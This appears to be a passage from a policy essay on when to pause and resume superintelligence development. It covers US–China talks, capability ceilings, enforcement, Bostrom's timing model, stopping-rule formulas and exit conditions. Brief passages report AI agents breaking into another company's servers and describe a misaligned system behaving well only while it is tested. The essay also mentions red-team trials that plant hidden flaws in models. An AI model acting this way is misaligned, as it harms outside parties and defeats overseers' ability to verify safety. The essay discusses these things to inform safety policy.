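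In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. According to Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives his account alongside a Chinese report that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In the same interview Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

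None of these announcements limits what either country may train. An incident channel could make a later pause easier to maintain, because governments that can ask about a suspicious event are less likely to restart a race over a false alarm. But the talks depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A wait of decades would have to last through many presidencies, and it could end as the Iran deal did, after a change of president.

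Supporters of a slowdown recognize that they are far from getting one. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it is still good to recommend the right policy, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### Benefits below the ceiling

Kokotajlo also disputes that waiting means giving up the benefits of AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. The Semafor columnist adds that today's systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. Businesses would need time and more data centres to make full use of those systems. If the columnist is right, people would continue to see new benefits even under a low ceiling on AI capabilities, at least for a few years.

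A high ceiling on AI capability would leave the public much more. Plan A expects systems at the level of the best human experts to cure various diseases and make the economy grow by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages a year. Governments would share the proceeds through a citizen's dividend, which in the scenario rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Astral Codex Ten describes the choice as a cancer cure in 2035 or a catastrophe in 2033. Patients and investors would have little reason to resent such a pause.

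The scenario even requires limits on economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 1.25 each year, or about nine over ten years, and China might fear being crushed. The plan therefore confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and formerly worked for the British government, does not expect growth of 50% in 2032. He thinks the plan moves much too quickly from AI systems that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all human labour. The plan's writers answer that he does not engage with their lengthy arguments for these forecasts, and they suspect that the real disagreement is about how capable AI will become. If Krier is right about the delays, the dividend would be far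 smaller during the years when governments most needed it to keep voters' support. But the systems above the ceiling would presumably face some of the same delays, so people would also give up less by waiting.

A pause is easier to defend politically if the permitted systems are very capable, but those systems also have the highest state hazard. The low capability ceiling that Scher and colleagues prefer offers voters much less. A developer that chooses the safest ceiling therefore cannot assume it will have the public support that a higher one might have earned.

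### The power to enforce a wait

Krier's more serious objection is that the plan would give governments dangerous powers in order to prevent a different danger. To enforce it, governments would monitor data centres through devices on their networks and could shut down most of the computing power used for training. He argues that states have caused the worst horrors of the past more often than businesses have. He thinks the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the agreement and would do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers.

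The AI Futures Project replies that the American government already has most of this power. It can inspect data centres, take control of a company's work under emergency production laws, and use export controls to stop a model's release. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see what the American government sees, and more companies and countries would have frontier systems. The project argues that this would leave power more widely spread than it is now.

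This is a good answer to the objection that control would be secret, but a weaker answer to the objection to control itself. People who can see that a regulator has banned a research method for a bad reason still need some way to overrule it. A reader also points out that a government using its existing powers uses up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. Plan A would make the use of those powers routine. In the discussion, one of its writers accepts that more government involvement in AI is a real downside for anyone who expects it to go badly, but says the plan uses markets where it can, for instance by letting companies trade permits under a fixed cap.

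The charge is harder for a sole developer to answer, because Plan A's reply depends on having many companies and countries at the frontier. A developer with no rivals would have the only frontier systems, and if it also enforced the ceiling, it could forbid others to build what it used itself. It would be safer to give enforcement to an organisation that owned no such systems and that courts could overrule. Publishing the developer's research, as Plan A requires, would give outsiders something to judge the developer by, but would also help them catch up.

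Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive over time. Barnett estimated in 2023 that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban on chipmaking raised prices elevenfold, hardware progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years, and better methods would shorten that time. Barnett concludes that nobody could sustain a pause for more than a few decades without something like a global police state, though he says he is uncertain. He illustrates this by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vision of citizens who must wear a collar of cameras and microphones, with officers on watch day and night.

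A commenter thinks Barnett is worried about the wrong danger, because people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted a totalitarian surveillance state. Barnett replies that totalitarian governments were common in the last century and that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. The commenter seems more likely to be right about a democracy that would have to build the surveillance from nothing, and Barnett about a state that already has much of it. Either way, inspectors in a few hundred data centres could not sustain the pause for thirty years unless progress in chips and methods also slowed.

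## What delay costs and when waiting should end

Even if the developer kept its resolve, no rival caught up, and the public supported the pause throughout, people would still die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also threaten civilisation for longer, if an aligned superintelligence could have helped to prevent them. The developer accepts these losses in return for a lower risk from AI, but at some point another year of waiting may do more harm than good.

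### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation they face a small risk of death every day, and that risk adds up. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but usually not for long.

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, and starts by counting their expected years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With an aligned superintelligence, he expects medicine to keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of 1,400 years left. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase the average number of years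 left as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would fall to 33%.

A developer can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. The LessWrong version of the paper gives the delays that maximise life expectancy, including these:

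| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of these delays are shorter than ten years. If research goes fast, it soon becomes safe enough to launch. If it goes very slowly, waiting seldom adds enough safety to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

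The best launch date also depends on Bostrom's other assumptions. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best when future years of life are not discounted. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay is 29 years, because later centuries of extra life count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is again best.

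He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In one of his scenarios, the system is available immediately and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% and 6.3 years if it is 80%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

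That is nearly the opposite of a low capability ceiling. It makes sense in the model because an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so an undeployed system poses no danger. But the Hugging Face agents broke into another company's servers although nobody had deployed them. Bostrom does test a doubling of the general death rate during the pause, which could stand in for such dangers, and the best pause in the 20% case shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months. But the model leaves out that a developer who expected the finished system to be so dangerous would have a reason not to build it yet.

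Some readers reject the whole approach. One commenter on LessWrong argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have gone extinct long ago. Bostrom answers that he does not endorse this standpoint all things considered, and that he is studying one part of a more complicated ethical view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

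### Future people and a lower death rate

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but disputes its inputs. He thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission when the decision could end humanity. Bostrom set the interests of future generations aside for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays could in theory be best if future people count and delay makes extinction less likely.

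Commenters on LessWrong disagree about how much weight ordinary people give to the future. One points to falling birth rates and a survey in which people, asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Another replies that people's concern for the future of humanity is incoherent but strong. People can undervalue their descendants, so neither answer settles what a developer ought to do. But a developer that gave future generations overwhelming weight might be imposing a view that few people today hold.

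Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 60 million, or 0.75%. But a constant 0.75% is also wrong for long waits, because it implies that the average person has another 133 years to live. Real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age. So Carlsmith's figure is better for a wait of a few years, and Bostrom's becomes more accurate for people now alive as the wait lengthens to decades.

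For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century. On his figures, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year, depending on which loss one counts. He thinks researchers could easily manage this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His main doubt is whether the world would become more dangerous during the pause, for instance because weaker AI systems had made biological weapons easier to produce. But he does not expect superintelligence to remove such dangers immediately, which makes an early launch less valuable.

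A developer could try to reduce the background losses while it waits. Bostrom gives the example of a therapy, due within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of death as they now face in ten. If AI systems below the ceiling can speed up medical research, they also make a longer wait tolerable.

### A rule for stopping

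The disagreement can be reduced to three numbers. The first, *P*, is the probability that launching superintelligence now would be catastrophic. The second, *r*, is the yearly rate at which research lowers that risk, so over a short time *t* the risk falls by about *rt* times its current value. The third, *m*, is the background loss, the chance per year of losing what the launch was supposed to save, whether that is a person's life or civilisation's future. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) derives the best time to launch for civilisation as a whole. Bostrom's basic formula for individuals gives the same answer if success removes the background loss entirely.

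The chance that a launch after *t* years succeeds is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*),

where the first factor is the chance of surviving until then. Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk of the launch at a rate of *rP* a year. It also loses some of the cases in which the launch would have gone well, at a rate of *m*(1 − *P*). So waiting pays while *rP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*), and the developer should launch once

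*P* = *m*/(*r* + *m*).

If the risk starts at *P*₀, this takes (1/*r*) × ln(*P*₀(*r* + *m*)/*m*) years. (Gan's condition for a useful pause makes a similar comparison, with the state hazard in place of the background loss.) With a starting risk of 20% and *r* at 0.2, the three death and catastrophe rates give very different answers:

| Background loss *m* a year | Launch when *P* reaches | Length of wait | Chance of success |
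|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (individual deaths, Bostrom) | 11.1% | 2.9 years | 83% |
| 0.75% (individual deaths, Carlsmith) | 3.6% | 8.6 years | 90% |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes, Carlsmith) | 0.5% | 18.5 years | 98% |

Launching at once would succeed 80% of the time, so on Bostrom's rate the wait gains very little.

If research goes ten times more slowly, with *r* at 0.02, a developer facing a background loss of 0.75% should launch whenever *P* is below 0.0075/0.0275, or 27%. *P* starts at 20%, so the developer should launch immediately. But at a background loss of 0.1%, it should still wait about 72 years. Slow research therefore removes the case for waiting if the developer counts only the people now alive, but may not if it cares mainly about humanity's survival.

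This is a simplified illustration, and nobody has measured *P* or *r*. The rule also gives no value to anything that happens before the launch. If researchers learn nothing (*r* = 0), it permits a launch at any risk short of certain disaster, because every other path eventually ends in loss. Carlsmith calls this focus on reaching a flourishing future an assumption with its own moral baggage. Bostrom's formula counts the years that people live before the launch, so the wait depends on how much longer people would live if the launch succeeded. For a starting risk of 20% and *r* at 0.2, his formula gives a wait of 3.1 years if success brings an average of 1,400 more years of life. If people would have only 60 more years with success, compared with 40 without it, the wait is 8.4 years.

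The background loss should also include the state hazard of any systems the developer keeps. If that hazard were 1% a month, as in the earlier example from Gan's equation, *m* would rise from 0.75% to almost 13% a year, and with *r* at 0.2 the developer could launch at any risk up to 39%. The developer would do better to shut down the dangerous systems than to launch at such a high risk.

Alignment might depend on a single discovery rather than improve gradually. If researchers have a chance *b* of making the discovery each year, a launch carries the same risk *P* every year until they make it, and is safe afterwards. A developer that waits for the discovery succeeds with probability *b*/(*b* + *m*), the chance that the discovery comes before the loss, so it should wait if *P* is above *m*/(*b* + *m*). This rule has the same form as the gradual one, but its answer doesn't change with time,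 so a developer that is right to start waiting should continue until the discovery arrives. With *P* at 20% and *m* at 0.75%, waiting is worthwhile if *b* is above 3% a year, even though the average wait could then be as long as 33 years.

Binder warns that the acceptable risk depends on who applies the rule. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should accept an AI risk of about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival has a higher *m*. If it puts its chance of destruction at 1% a year, it will accept about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead this government to launch, at eight times the risk that is best for humanity. A sole developer needn't fear a rival's superintelligence, but its *m* may still be high if its leaders are old, ill or at war.

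### Four exit conditions

An exit condition is the test a developer must meet before it resumes development beyond the ceiling. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, contains one of the best-known exit conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead.

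Requiring a consensus makes it harder for a developer to fool itself, since it must also convince people who have different assumptions and no stake in the project. But if nobody understands alignment, experts may agree for the same bad reason, such as that every system so far has behaved well. They may also keep disagreeing after someone finds a method that works, and the statement sets no threshold for how many dissenters would block a launch. With only one frontier developer, most experts with direct access to its systems would be its employees.

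Public consent is no better as evidence of safety, because the public would mostly have to rely on those experts. But it can settle whose interests count, which scientists have no special authority to decide. The choice between a background loss of 2.5% and one of 0.1% is largely a choice of this kind. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

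The step-by-step approval that Carlsmith favours depends on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case breaks a main claim, such as that running the system inside the company will not cause a catastrophe, into smaller claims that reviewers can check. Carlsmith would allow for lowering the standard for approval if unapproved projects were catching up.

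For a weak system, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do great harm. For a stronger one, it can argue that guards and monitors would stop it. Once a system is too capable for any guard to contain, the developer has to argue that it is aligned, and nobody yet knows how to support that claim. Stepwise approval therefore works best for systems weaker than the ones for which the developer most needs it. But it at least shows reviewers which claim is weak, which a general statement that the system is safe would not do.

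Formal proof is the highest standard, but it only partly solves the problem of recognising success. A mathematician can check a proof without having been able to find it, but the proof would show only that the system meets a written specification. Somebody still has to judge whether the specification captures what people intend. If it doesn't, a correct proof would lead the developer to resume too early. If no proof is possible for systems like today's, the developer would never resume, or would have to wait for an entirely different kind of AI.

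Carlsmith argues against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus, because the background losses continue in the meantime. In the stopping-rule example with *r* at 0.2, waiting until *P* fell to one in ten thousand would take 38 years. With a background loss of 0.1% a year, the developer's chance of success would be 96%, compared with 98% if it had stopped waiting at the best time. With a loss of 0.75% a year, its chance would be 75%, which is worse than if it had launched immediately.

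The marginal rule lets the developer launch without certainty, but it depends on estimates of *P* and *r* from the people who least understand the danger. It also allows a launch at higher risk if research slows down, so a developer eager to build could qualify by neglecting alignment research. An outside body would have to judge whether learning had really stalled, and whether more money, a different team or a slightly higher ceiling might restart it.

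The conditions can be combined. A safety case would supply the estimate of *P*, independent experts would challenge it, and a public decision about whose losses count would settle *m*. The rule would then give the risk at which to stop waiting. That result would depend on the estimate of *P*, which may be badly wrong.

### Knowing when you know enough

Bostrom's paper includes a model of safety testing in which a system's true initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. A system whose current risk is 20% has a 20% chance of failing each test. After each result, the developer updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working.

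Such tests quickly expose very dangerous systems. If the risk stays the same across tests, a system with an 80% risk has about one chance in 3,000 of passing five in a row. A 20% system passes all five 33% of the time, and a 10% system 59% of the time. Five passes are therefore weak evidence of whether the risk is 10% or 20%, though under the stopping rule that difference could easily decide whether to launch.

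In the model, testing brings small gains. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that real tests might help more by showing researchers what to fix.

Real tests might also help less than those in the model, which assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A misaligned system that recognised a test could behave well until deployment. Passing would then be no evidence of safety, however many tests the system passed. To know whether its tests can catch such a system, the developer needs some of the understanding that the tests are meant to confirm.

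Researchers can partly get around this by having one team secretly train a flaw into a model and another team try to find it with the proposed method. They could also record predictions of how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations before they train it. A theory that kept making correct and surprising predictions would deserve more trust than a model that kept passing tests. But all of these trials would use systems at or below the ceiling, and the developer wants to know about a system above it. A flaw that people know how to plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

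The developer can therefore err by accepting a method that does not work or by rejecting one that does. The discovery version of the stopping rule gives a rough idea of how much each mistake matters. In the following table, launching without a working method carries a 20% risk, and the chance of finding one is 5% a year. In the third row, false discoveries turn up as often as real ones, and the developer accepts both. Launching after a false discovery still carries a 20% risk. In the fourth row, the developer accepts no false discoveries but fails to recognise half of the real ones.

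| | Chance of success at *m* = 0.75% | At *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 80% | 80% |
| Wait and make no mistakes | 87% | 98% |
| Wait, but accept false discoveries too | 84% | 89% |
| Wait, but miss half of the real discoveries | 77% | 96% |

If the developer counts individual deaths, missing real discoveries is the worse mistake and makes waiting worse than launching at once, but if it counts only existential catastrophes, accepting false discoveries is much worse. A developer that gives great weight to future generations should therefore set a strict standard of evidence, while one that cares mainly about people now alive should be more willing to take a chance. The table treats the two mistakes separately, but in practice a stricter standard means accepting fewer false discoveries and missing more real ones.

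At the extreme, the developer never resumes, which is the outcome Barnett fears. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A developer could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Or each new set of leaders might be in good health, so that waiting a few more decades is the sensible choice for them.

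Bostrom sees an advantage in a leading company's pause because it ends on its own once somebody catches up. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion, because nothing forces it to decide. Such a developer would have to set its own deadlines, for example by publishing its estimates of *P*, *r* and *m* every two years and explaining why they still favoured waiting. Reviewers could then ask what evidence would change its mind. If the developer could name none, more research would not end the wait.
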